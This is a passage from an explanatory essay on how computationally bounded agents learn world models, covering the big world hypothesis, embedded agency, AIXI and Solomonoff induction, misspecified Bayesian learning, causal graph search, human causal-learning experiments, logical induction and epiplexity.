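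Javed and Sutton argue that more computing power also makes the world more complex, so faster computers may not give an agent a complete model of it. Better sensors produce more data to model, and other agents become harder to predict. An agent playing Go against a beginner can treat the opponent's moves as nearly random, but to predict AlphaZero, a program that plays at a superhuman level, it would have to model AlphaZero's whole strategy.

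The opposing view is that many problems have simple solutions, which a large enough agent can learn once and keep. A table of the products of all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits would have 10²⁰ entries, but long multiplication covers them all and fits on a page. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the related *platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues, which holds that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their reasons include that few functions can solve many tasks at once, so networks that have to do so end up alike, and that networks favour simple functions. However, networks could also converge by leaving out the same things, so their convergence does not show that they have captured most of the world.

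The answer to this dispute depends on whether the agent's task has a solution that is both short to write down and quick to carry out, not on the size of the world. Long multiplication is both. Perfect chess has a short solution, which is to search every line of play to the end, but this takes far too long to be useful.

An agent can save memory by looking again instead of remembering. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark that "the world is its own best model". But looking does not show the agent what would happen if it acted differently. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent whose regret stays within a set limit over a wide range of long tasks must encode a model of its environment in its policy. If an agent cannot learn such a model, nobody can guarantee that it will do well on long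 tasks. It is unclear how far the result extends to agents that see only part of their environment, as nearly all real agents do.

### An agent made of the same stuff as its world

Formal theories usually treat the agent and the world as separate. Traditional ones put no limit on the agent's size, while some recent ones impose a limit by decree. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, derive the limit from the agent's place in the world instead. Their argument has four steps:

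1. The world is an unlimited collection of cells. Every cell follows the same rule, and its next state depends only on itself and a few neighbours. The rule is *universal*, meaning that with the right starting pattern the cells can carry out any computer program. The Game of Life meets both conditions.
2. The agent is a finite patch of cells that works as an automaton. It reads some input cells, updates its internal cells and sets some output cells.
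3. If everything outside can affect the patch only through its input cells, the patch relates to the rest of the grid just as an ordinary agent relates to an environment that it sees only in part.
4. A finite patch has finitely many internal states, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce.

Suppose the agent has ten internal cells, each with two possible states, and its input never changes. It has at most 1,024 internal states, so within 1,024 steps it must return to a state it has been in before. From then on it repeats itself, and it can never produce a pattern that takes 1,025 steps to repeat. An eleventh cell would double the number of states, but there are some patterns that an agent of any finite size cannot produce.

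The proof assumes a finite agent in an infinite, deterministic world, although Lewandowski and colleagues note that the rule governing how the world changes could also allow several possible next states. Given these assumptions, the conclusion that the world exceeds the agent is hardly surprising. The proof also does not show that the agent needs any of the behaviour it cannot produce; a thermostat, for example, does its job well with very few states.

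To argue that an embedded agent should never stop learning, Lewandowski and colleagues give it a particular goal, which they call *interactivity*:

$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}).$$

Here K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given the past ones. An agent that repeats something simple scores close to zero because its future is easy to describe even without its past. A purely random agent also scores close to zero because its past doesn't help describe its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience, and an agent that stops learning scores lower. This is a good reason to keep learning only if the agent's goal is to score high.

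Lewandowski and colleagues also claim that interactivity cannot exceed the agent's capacity by more than a constant, because the agent generates the behaviour. But the behaviour includes what the agent observes, so an idle agent that repeatedly observed the same long random sequence would have high interactivity. The claim therefore seems to hold only where the agent observes nothing but its own output, as in the paper's experiments.

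### Why nobody can compute the universal mixture

Solomonoff's universal mixture covers every computable hypothesis. To calculate its sum exactly, a reasoner would have to know which programs print the observations *x*. A program that has printed nothing after a million steps might still print *x* later, or it might run forever without doing so. As the reasoner runs more programs for longer, the total approaches the right answer from below, but the reasoner never knows how much is still missing.

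An agent would benefit from knowing which programs will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. Suppose a program H could do it. We could then write a program D that obtains its own code, runs H on it to predict whether D will stop, and does the opposite. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. Either way, H is wrong about D. The proof works because a program can contain its own description.

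A similar argument shows that there is no cleverer way to compute the mixture. If a machine could compute the mixture's predictions, a program could use them to print the symbol predicted to be less likely at every step. The mixture would then be wrong about every symbol of the program's output. But that output would be a computable sequence, and the mixture makes only finitely many mistakes on any computable sequence, so no such machine can exist.

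The same problem affects AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which uses a version of the mixture to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it treats itself as outside the world it acts on, with a policy that nothing in the world can overwrite. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate in the way described above, and AIXI itself cannot be approximated that way. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, a world that contains a second AIXI would therefore not be among the worlds the first one considers, and theorems that assume the true world is among them would not apply. An obvious fix is to use the universal mixture to predict the agent's own actions as well as its observations. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness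 Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, researchers usually assume that this fails, but nobody has proved it.

### What a time limit gains and costs

Several methods make the ideal computable by taking running time into account.

Leonid Levin's 1973 search method applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs side by side and gives each program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the running time. If some program of ℓ bits solves the problem in *t* steps, the search succeeds within about 2^ℓ × *t* steps. It is therefore slower than the best program by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. At a billion steps a second, the search would find a 30-bit program that needs a thousand steps within about 18 minutes. A 60-bit program that needs as many steps could take 37,000 years to find. The method is also less useful for prediction, because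 an agent can check a program against past observations but not against future ones.

AIXItl is Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward. AIXItl discards any program without a proof that it never overestimates its reward, then takes the action from the remaining program with the highest estimate. It does at least as well as any agent within the same limits that has such a proof. But AIXItl needs about 2^*l* × *t* steps per decision, far more than the *t* steps it allows each program.

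The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, favours programs that are fast as well as short. Roughly, it divides a program's weight by its running time. A 20-bit program that runs for a billion steps then gets about the same weight as a 50-bit program that finishes in one step. Because slow programs count for little, a reasoner can stop after a finite time and know how large the remaining error could be. However, the prior is biased against worlds whose laws are short but slow to compute, and the calculation can still take exponentially long.

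### What happens when every model is wrong?

A real agent considers far fewer models than any of these methods, and the true one may not be among them. The first question about this problem, called misspecification, is what Bayes' rule still guarantees.

Demski and Garrabrant explain that a Bayesian's predictions can never do much worse than those of any model on the list. Their total loss exceeds a model's by at most log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the model's prior. The tenant gave the sensor model a prior of 0.2, so the tenant's total loss will exceed that model's by at most about 2.3 bits, whatever the truth about the garden. But the agent's stated probabilities may not match actual frequencies, its conclusions about what causes what may be wrong, and its beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

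In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk described where belief goes in the long run. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, then under mild conditions belief concentrates on the models closest to the truth in relative entropy. The relative entropy of a model Q from the truth P is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits per observation that an agent uses if it encodes data from the true distribution P with a code based on its model Q. The model closest to P by this measure is therefore the one that compresses the data best.

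For example, suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. Each head triples the odds in favour of the 75% model, and each tail divides them by three. The true figure is 60%, so both models are wrong, but the 75% model is closer, with a relative entropy of 0.08 bits per toss compared with 0.40 for the 25% model. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds favour the 75% model by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to one.

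So the agent becomes almost certain of something false. Its favoured model is useless even for compression, because encoding a toss with it takes 1.05 bits on average, while writing down heads or tails takes 1 bit. Bayes' rule does not reveal the error, because it only compares the models on the list with one another. The agent could detect the error by comparing the model with the data directly, since a coin with a 75% chance of heads would very rarely give as few as 60 heads in 100 tosses.

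If the coin is fair, both models are equally far from the truth, and the agent's belief never settles. The odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there have been. After 100 tosses, heads and tails differ by about eight on average, which makes the odds about 6,600 to one in favour of one model or the other. But the difference keeps returning to zero, however long the tossing goes on, so the agent repeatedly becomes almost certain of one model and then of the other.

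### Evidence that no model can explain

In the coin example, any sequence of heads and tails was possible under both models. But sometimes an agent sees something that all its models rule out, and Bayes' rule then requires dividing by zero.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, give their agent a backup set of beliefs for every such surprise. In their example, a story from colonial India, a British governor offers a bounty for dead cobras. The governor's causal model is that the bounty leads people to hunt snakes, and hunting reduces the number of snakes, so the expected payoff is −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people start breeding cobras to collect the money, many of the snakes escape, and the payoff is −5. The model cannot explain this, so the governor switches to a backup model that includes breeding, and then cancels the bounty.

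The governor recovers because Halpern and colleagues stipulate that the backup is the true model. They treat backup beliefs as a description of how the agent will react, not as something it has thought of in advance. So their framework does not explain how a real agent would come up with the idea of breeding.

In another of their examples, the members of a tribe perform a ritual every morning because they believe the sun will not rise without it. The sun rises every day, as their model predicts. They also believe that skipping the ritual would be disastrous, so they never skip it and never find out that the model is wrong. Halpern and colleagues call this a *steady state*, in which the best action, given the agent's beliefs, produces no evidence that would change them. They prove that if nothing happens by chance and the true model is at least among the backups, the agent always reaches a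 steady state, because each change of belief eliminates at least one of finitely many models. An agent in a steady state can still be wrong, as the tribe is.

When chance is involved, the agent may never settle on a model. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. In one of its models, right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%, while the other model reverses these figures. Both actually succeed 50% of the time. If the agent believes that right is better, it chooses right and succeeds only half the time, as the other model predicts. It therefore comes to believe that left is better, chooses left, and again succeeds only half the time, so it switches back. This cycle continues forever. No single result surprises the agent, because both models allow for success and failure, so it never turns to its backup beliefs.

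Berk's result assumes that the observations come from a fixed source, so it does not cover this case, where the agent's choices determine what it observes. Each model is wrong only about the option it favours. While the agent chooses right, the model that favours left therefore predicts the results perfectly, and the model that favours right loses about 0.21 bits per attempt. When the agent switches to left, the two models' scores are reversed.

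An agent may also suspect that its list of models is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Halpern and colleagues represent this by giving each action a probability ξ of leading to an unforeseeable discovery with value *v*\*. The action is then worth ξ*v*\* + (1 − ξ)*u*, where *u* is its value if no discovery occurs. Suppose a familiar action is worth 10 and cannot lead to a discovery, while an unfamiliar one has a 20% chance of a discovery and is otherwise worth 8. The agent should try the unfamiliar action only if a discovery would be worth more than 18. If both actions' known values were 6 lower, the threshold would fall to 12, so an agent has more reason to explore when its known options are poor. But it has to guess both ξ and *v*\*, since they depend on models it has not thought of.

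## How can an agent search for models without trying them all?

An agent can keep one model and improve it by small changes. In a causal graph, the usual changes are adding, removing or reversing an arrow. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair can have an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no arrow. Changing one pair therefore gives at most 90 new graphs. At each step the agent compares these graphs instead of all 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible ones. Each comparison is also quick, because changing an arrow affects only the scores of the one or two variables whose direct causes have changed.

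Hill climbing, or greedy search, moves to the best neighbour each time and stops when no neighbour scores higher than the current graph. It needs to store only the current graph and the data. It always stops eventually, because every move improves the score and there are finitely many graphs. Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, note that it usually finds a good graph faster than methods that sometimes move to a worse one. But it can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a graph that is more probable than all its neighbours but less probable than some graph further away.

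### A search that gets stuck

This can happen with just three variables. Suppose the tenant's sprinkler has no sensor and runs on half of all days, whatever the weather. It rains on 30% of days, and rain and the sprinkler wet the grass with the same probabilities as before. The correct graph has one arrow from rain to wet grass, one from the sprinkler to wet grass, and none between rain and the sprinkler.

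The tenant has 1,000 days of records, whose frequencies match these probabilities. The tenant scores each graph by its description length, and each number needed to specify the strengths of the arrows adds about 5 bits (half of log₂ 1,000, a standard approximation). The search starts with no arrows.

| Step | Arrows in the graph | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 2,885 |
| 1 | grass → sprinkler | 2,622 |
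| 2 | grass → sprinkler, grass → rain | 2,416 |
| 3 | grass → sprinkler, grass → rain, rain → sprinkler | 2,260 |
| Correct graph | rain → grass, sprinkler → grass | 2,255 |

Linking the sprinkler to the grass saves the most bits at step 1. The two directions tie, and the tenant happens to pick the wrong one. The same happens with rain at step 2. The graph now implies that rain and the sprinkler are independent once we know whether the grass is wet. In the records they are not, so the search adds a third arrow.

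It then stops, because no single change would reduce the number of bits. Removing any arrow would add at least 156 bits. Reversing the arrow between the grass and the sprinkler would create a cycle, and reversing either of the others would leave the total at 2,260 bits. The final graph reproduces the records perfectly and is only 5 bits longer than the correct one, but it wrongly implies that hosing the lawn would raise the chance of rain from 30% to 50%.

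If the tenant had picked the right direction at step 1, the search would have reached the correct graph at step 2. A tenant who breaks ties by flipping a coin gets stuck one time in four, so ten separate searches would all fail only about once in a million. Another remedy is to allow moves that leave the score unchanged. The tenant could reverse the arrow between grass and rain, then the one between grass and sprinkler, and then save 5 bits by removing the arrow between rain and sprinkler. Because finding the best graph is NP-hard, no such remedy is likely to be both fast and reliable on every problem.

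### Accepting a worse model now and then

Random sampling escapes such traps by sometimes moving to a worse graph. In one version, Gibbs sampling, the agent picks a pair of variables and leaves every other arrow unchanged. It then chooses at random among the pair's three states (no arrow, or an arrow in either direction), excluding any that would create a cycle. The chance of choosing each state is proportional to the probability of the resulting graph given the data.

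Each extra bit of description length halves a graph's probability. In the tenant's stuck graph, the two directions for the arrow between grass and rain are therefore equally likely. Once the sampler has reversed that arrow, the two directions between grass and sprinkler are equally likely too. After both reversals, having no arrow between rain and sprinkler is about 32 times as probable as having one in each direction separately, so the sampler removes the arrow with a probability of about 94% when it next considers that pair.

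In the long run, the share of time the sampler spends on each graph matches the graph's probability. The agent can use these shares to estimate how confident it should be in any particular arrow, which it cannot do with hill climbing. But the agent cannot tell from this guarantee how long the run must be.

A staircase lamp has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and lights when exactly one of them is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, then neither switch alone gives any information about the lamp. With 1,000 observations, adding an arrow from one switch to the lamp worsens the model's score by 5 bits because it doesn't improve the predictions, but adding the second arrow then improves the score by about 1,000 bits. A hill climber that starts without arrows never adds the first one, because it only accepts changes that improve the score. A sampler sometimes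 accepts worse graphs, so it adds the first arrow after a few dozen attempts. If the only way to the correct graph passed through one that was 50 bits worse, the sampler would need about 2⁵⁰ attempts, or a million billion.

### Do people search this way?

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared theorists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, replacing one beam at a time while the rest keeps them afloat. Bramley and colleagues turn this image into a procedure that people might follow when they learn a causal graph:

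1. The learner keeps a single graph, along with the evidence gathered since that graph last changed.
2. After each new observation, the learner picks a pair of variables and reconsiders the arrow between them in the light of the recent evidence, taking the rest of the graph for granted. The learner does this a few times and then stops.
3. If the graph has changed, the learner forgets the evidence and starts collecting again.

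The old evidence still has some influence, because it helped determine the graph from which the next search begins. But this learner no longer has the long-run guarantee of Gibbs sampling. A few misleading results can lead it to remove or reverse an arrow that hundreds of forgotten observations supported.

Bramley and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with 139 people and ran two new ones, with 120 and 111. Participants saw circles on a screen representing the components of a hidden causal system. On each test they could fix any component on or off and watch what the others did. After each test they drew arrows to show which components they thought affected which.

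In the first new experiment, each participant studied five systems of three components, with six tests each, and five systems of four components, with eight tests each. Depending on the group, a cause activated its effect 90% or 75% of the time, and components came on by themselves 10% or 25% of the time. Participants earned 10 cents for each connection they had right at a randomly chosen test. The screen did not show their previous answer, so they could not save effort by leaving it unchanged.

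Participants identified between 48% and 60% of the connections correctly, depending on the type of system, compared with 33% for guessing. An ideal Bayesian with the same evidence would have done significantly better. Chains were the hardest type. When someone switches on the first component of a chain, the second and third often come on too, so the first seems to act directly on the third. To check whether it does, the learner has to hold the middle component off while switching on the first, which participants often failed to try.

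Their guesses also changed slowly. With three components, they altered an average of 0.92 connections between guesses, whereas a learner who drew a fresh graph each time from the ideal Bayesian's probabilities would have altered 1.47. With four components, the figures were 1.69 and 2.94.

Bramley and colleagues then fitted six models to each person's sequence of guesses. The scores below measure how badly each model fits everyone's guesses, with a penalty for adjustable parameters, so lower is better.

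| Model | What the learner does | Total score | People it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurath's ship | Repairs one graph using recent evidence | 93,381 | 85 |
| Simple endorsement | Draws arrows from whatever was switched on to whatever then came on, and removes arrows to whatever did not | 94,326 | 80 |
| Win-stay, lose-sample | Keeps a graph until a surprise, then draws another from the ideal probabilities, using all the evidence | 97,643 | 102 |
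| Random edits | Makes small changes regardless of the evidence | 101,837 | 70 |
| Ideal Bayesian, with some noise | Favours the most probable graph | about 121,000 | 28 |
| Guessing | Picks any graph | 149,313 | 4 |

(The paper's text prints the ideal Bayesian's score as 1,207,209, which must be a misprint, since the results for the separate experiments imply a total of about 121,000.)

Neurath's ship fits best overall, but only narrowly, and simple endorsement fits the last experiment better. Win-stay, lose-sample best describes more individuals than any other model. However, the analysis behind these counts often misses learners who follow Neurath's ship. When Bramley and colleagues simulated 370 such learners, the analysis classified only 155 correctly and labelled 172 as random editors. It almost never labelled random editors as followers of Neurath's ship. I take the experiments as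 good evidence that most people do something that needs much less computation than ideal Bayesian learning, and weak evidence about exactly what they do.

The three leading models all assume that people keep a single graph in mind, but Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, review several experiments that suggest otherwise. In one, Acuña and Schrater asked people to choose repeatedly among options whose rewards might or might not be linked. If the rewards are linked, people can learn about the other options by trying one, so they need to explore less. When the evidence about the link was ambiguous, participants explored an intermediate amount, as if they were weighing both possibilities.

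An experiment by Musolff and Zimmermann may reconcile these results. Participants knew that one of two models determined the outcome. When the experimenters supplied both models' predictions, participants combined them. When participants had to work out the predictions themselves, they did so only for the more likely model, though they still said they were unsure which was right. People may therefore remember several models but calculate with only one.

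A learner also has to decide which test to run next. With three components, each set to on, off or free, there are 27 possible tests, each with up to eight outcomes. An ideal learner would weigh all of these under all 25 graphs. Bramley and colleagues propose that people instead pick a narrow question and look for a test that answers it. When they asked 111 participants to explain their choices, the most common reason for the first test was to see what one component affected. For later tests, the most common reason was usually to check a particular connection. Only five people gave the same kind of reason for all six tests.

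### Building new concepts out of old ones

People are often better at checking a causal model than at coming up with one. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen, participants saw pairs of candidate models and could consult up to 18 charts of correlations. Three fifths of them consistently rejected the wrong models, and tripling the stakes did not help the others. But someone must first think of the right candidate, and graph search cannot help if the list of variables leaves out the one that matters. Ambuehl and colleagues cite seaweed farmers who never learned that one aspect of their method mattered because they had never paid attention to it.

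Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2012 that children search for whole theories, including concepts that nobody has pointed out to them. As *Making sense of sensory input* (2019) explains, their program starts with observed facts, such as which objects stick together, and looks for short lists of rules and hidden properties from which all the facts follow. For example, among ten magnets and forty iron nails, 445 pairs can stick together. Two rules (magnets stick to magnets, and magnets stick to iron) and fifty labels, one per object, account for all of them. The preference for short lists prevents the program from restating the facts as its theory.

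Like the graph sampler, the program stores one theory, alters it at random, and keeps the new version if it is better. It sometimes keeps a worse version, though less often the worse it is. It also has the graph sampler's weakness on a larger scale, because there are so many sets of rules that random local changes rarely find a good one without further guidance. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) adds that even finding one highly probable program is often intractable, and that in some domains people may have no clever way around this.

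Reusing earlier discoveries is one kind of guidance. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, asked people to work out how a "magic egg" changes the length of a stick that it touches. The egg has stripes and spots, and the stick has segments. The correct rule is

new length = stripes × old length − spots.

Zhao and colleagues' model builds rules from seven basic terms (stripes, spots, length and the numbers 0 to 3) and three operations (plus, minus and times). There are 6,174 ways to write a rule with two operations. If the learner has already found "stripes × length" and stored it as a single term, the correct rule needs only one more operation. There are 192 ways to write a rule with one operation and eight terms, so the stored concept makes the search about 32 times smaller.

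The model keeps a library of such concepts. At each step it draws a candidate rule from the library, checks it against the examples, and adds at most three of the successful rules, along with their parts, to the library. Later searches treat these additions as basic terms.

If people learn like this, the order of the examples should matter. Zhao and colleagues tested this with six examples in two batches of three. One group first saw the three simple examples, in which only the stripes had an effect, and then three with both stripes and spots. Another group saw the batches in the opposite order. The first batch stayed on the screen, so by the end both groups could see the same six examples.

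At the end, 38% of the group that began with the simple examples described the correct rule, compared with 6% of the others. That group's predictions for new eggs were right 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the others and 6% by chance. Of those who had worked out from the first batch that one feature multiplies the length, 79% went on to find the full rule.

Most people who began with the harder examples invented a complicated rule. One wrote that the stick shrinks if there are more stripes than dots, stays the same if the numbers are equal, and grows if there are more dots. After seeing the simple examples, half of the people with complicated rules kept their rules or made them more elaborate. An ideal Bayesian would reach the same conclusion in either order, because multiplying the same probabilities in a different order gives the same result.

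Zhao and colleagues also gave some people a second batch that fitted two rules equally well, the correct one and "stripes × (old length − spots)". These people had learned to multiply in the first batch. A quarter of them gave the correct rule and only one person gave the alternative, although the two rules are equally short. We would expect this if these people had stored "stripes × length" and then subtracted from it.

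A simpler explanation, that people are used to multiplying before they subtract, does not fully explain the result. To test it, Zhao and colleagues showed other participants the two batches in reverse order, so that they saw the subtraction first. Only 9% of them gave the original rule, compared with 25% of those who saw the multiplication first.

### Assumptions that shrink the search

Knowledge about kinds of things can rule out most models before the search begins. Suppose three of the tenant's ten variables describe the weather, three describe devices and four describe the state of the ground. The tenant assumes that weather can affect devices and the ground, that devices can affect the ground, and that no other influences exist. This leaves 33 possible arrows, and therefore 2³³ (about 9 billion) graphs instead of 4.2 × 10¹⁸. One independence test per possible arrow is then enough, as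 with a known causal order.

Some assumptions of this kind may be innate. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) treats "core knowledge" as essential to making the search for a world model tractable. Psychologists use this term for expectations that infants seem to have very early, for example that objects still exist when hidden and that some things around them are agents with goals.

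Assuming that something has a goal is an especially effective way to reduce the number of models an agent must consider. Suppose a cat is in a garden divided into 100 squares. A model of the cat might specify which of four directions it takes from each square, and there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, such models. If we assume that the cat is heading for one particular square by a direct route, there are only 100 possibilities, and watching it take a few steps will eliminate most of them. The same assumption would mislead us about a leaf blowing across the lawn. A built-in assumption saves work by excluding models, so the agent cannot find the true model if the assumption excludes it.

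Assumptions about objects can also help machines learn faster. AXIOM is a program that models a video game as a set of interacting objects. Da Costa and colleagues report that it masters arcade games within 10,000 steps of play and needs far less experience than standard deep learning methods.

*Theory-based reinforcement learning* combines such assumptions with a search over programs. Each hypothesis is a short program that represents a possible set of rules for the game the agent is playing. The agent stores a set of these programs with their probabilities, uses them to plan its moves, and chooses some moves to find out which program is right. *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents* (Da Costa, 2024) describes tests on a suite of simplified Atari games. The agent learned about as efficiently as people did on average, and its progress over time looked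 similar to theirs.

However, this agent had an advantage that people do not have in the real world. Its hypotheses were all the programs, up to a certain length, that could be written in the same language as the games, so the true rules were guaranteed to be among them. Da Costa points out that nobody knows which language the real world is "written" in, so the designer of an agent cannot easily provide a list of hypotheses that includes the truth. Even for the simplified games the list was extremely long, and for a more complex world it might be too long to search. The results show that an agent can learn quickly by searching over programs when it has the right building blocks, but they do not show how it would get them.

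### Learning to bet on what one cannot compute

These methods guarantee little to an agent with limited computing power. Two theories offer substantial guarantees because they require less of the agent at any given moment, though more over time.

The first is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that the agent has not had time to prove or disprove. Each probability is the price, in an imaginary market, of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true. A slow but reliable process keeps proving theorems, which settles more and more of the bets. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

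For example, take the claims that the binary digits of π in positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are 1. As far as anyone can tell, half of these claims are true, and no quick method predicts which. If the agent kept pricing the tickets at 60 cents, a trader could sell one for each claim and make an average of 10 cents per ticket. The agent must not allow this to continue forever, so its prices have to approach 50 cents, which is a sensible estimate that it reaches without computing the digits.

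This partly answers Savage's problem about betting on a remote digit of π, but Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The requirement also applies only to the long run, so the prices may be arbitrarily bad on any given day.

The second theory, presented by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, is about an agent that makes a series of decisions. Each time, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward (between 0 and 1), and then receives the actual reward. It also has a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward. The agent has to meet two conditions.

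The first is that it must not overestimate in the long run. On average, its estimates must not stay above the rewards it actually gets:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\text{estimate}_t - \text{reward}_t) \le 0.$$

The second condition applies to any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects. The agent may go on rejecting it only if it has good evidence against it. To get this evidence, it has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendation on some occasions. The hypothesis's record is

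$$\text{record} = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{tests}} (\text{reward}_t - \text{promise}_t),$$

and it must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

Suppose in every round the agent can take either a sure reward of 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if a new, remote digit of π is 1, and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.9. Each test lowers its record by 0.4 on average, so after 100 tests the record is about −40 and the agent can safely ignore it. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. Its record rises by 0.01 per test on average, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it, and the agent's own estimate has to reach at least 0.49. Because the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must then earn that much on average, which it can do only by taking the bet nearly every time. If the sure reward were 0.6, by the same reasoning the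 agent would take the sure reward.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent with limited computing power can satisfy both conditions, for example by running an auction among its hypotheses. The agent gives every hypothesis an account and adds a small allowance of 1/*t* to it in round *t*. The hypothesis with the highest promise that its account can cover wins the round. The agent follows the winner's recommendation and uses its promise as an estimate. It then subtracts the promised amount from the winner's account and adds the reward it received.

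No account can go below zero, so the agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total of the allowances. With ten hypotheses, that limit is about 144 after a million rounds, or an average of 0.00014 per round. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, its account must have been too small to cover the promise. The allowances add up without limit, so an account can stay that small only if the hypothesis's record keeps getting worse.

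The theory also handles cases where the outcome depends on the agent's own reasoning. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and a second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew everything and always took the better option would contradict itself, because whichever option it was going to take, the other would be worth more. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent instead learns from the rewards it receives. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct, while one that recommends the second earns nothing whenever the agent tests it. So the agent learns to take the first option.

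It would also do better than the agent described earlier, which switched forever between left and right because each of its models overestimated one option. Testing would discredit any hypothesis that predicted 75% success from either choice, so the agent would learn to expect 50% success, though it might continue to switch.

More generally, if some option always gives at least a certain reward, the agent learns to get at least that much on average. It also learns to value bets at their average pay-off, whether they are random or only look random to an agent with its computing power.

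These results hold only in the limit, so an agent could choose absurdly for its first billion decisions and still satisfy both conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues say that we cannot use their theory to work out what odds to accept on an unproven conjecture, and that no theory could give us the best way to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. In the auction, the agent must also run every hypothesis it considers, so it needs more computing power than any single hypothesis does.

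I think the more serious limitation is that the theory judges each choice only by its immediate reward. The agent has to keep testing hypotheses that predict higher rewards than it expects, and some tests have lasting consequences. If the agent tested a hypothesis by trying a new way of heating the house, and the house burned down, the theory would count only the low reward in that round.

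## What can an agent learn about a world it cannot compute?

An agent that cannot calculate exactly what will happen may still be able to predict it roughly. Conway's Game of Life is a good example because one short rule governs everything in it, but applying that rule step by step soon requires a lot of computation. Predicting a single cell 1,000 steps ahead takes about 1.3 billion updates. Looking ten times as far ahead takes about a thousand times as many, because there are ten times as many steps over an area a hundred times as large.

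Some patterns can be predicted without computing every step. A *block* is a square of four live cells. Each survives because it has three live neighbours, and no dead cell has the three live neighbours it needs to come to life, so a block left alone never changes. A *glider* is a group of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who spots a glider in an empty part of the grid can divide 1,000 by four to predict that it will move 250 cells diagonally in 1,000 steps.

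However, this shortcut takes extra knowledge. Gliders are not part of the rule, so the observer has to learn what they look like, how fast they move and what happens when they hit something. Two gliders can collide in more than 70 ways, some of which destroy both gliders while others leave a block or something larger. The observer therefore needs more concepts than one with unlimited computing power, which could just apply the rule.

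### Structure and noise under a time limit

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how much a limited observer can learn from data. They use description length, the bits for the model plus the bits for the data, but allow only models that run within a time limit *T*. The best such model for data *X* is

$$P^* = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\; \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big] \Big\},$$

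where $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that finish within the limit, |*P*| is a program's length in bits, and 𝔼 is an average over the data that the source might produce. The two parts of the total for the best model are

$$\text{epiplexity} = |P^*|, \qquad \text{time-bounded entropy} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P^*(X)\big].$$

Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

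Suppose an observer can choose among three models to describe how some Game of Life boards turn out, given how they started. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Time needed | Bits to state the model | Bits left unpredicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual share of live cells | Little | 50 | 90,000 | 90,050 |
| A catalogue of objects and collisions | Moderate | 8,000 | 20,000 | 28,000 |
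| The rule, applied step by step | A great deal | 300 | 0 | 300 |

An observer with very little time can use only the first model, so the epiplexity is 50 bits. With more time, the catalogue gives the shortest total, and epiplexity rises to 8,000 bits. With enough time to apply the rule, epiplexity falls to 300 bits. Extra time never increases the total, but it can raise or lower epiplexity.

A catalogue entry that takes 300 bits to state and saves 2 bits per board is worth including only when there are more than 150 boards. Epiplexity therefore tends to grow with the size of the dataset.

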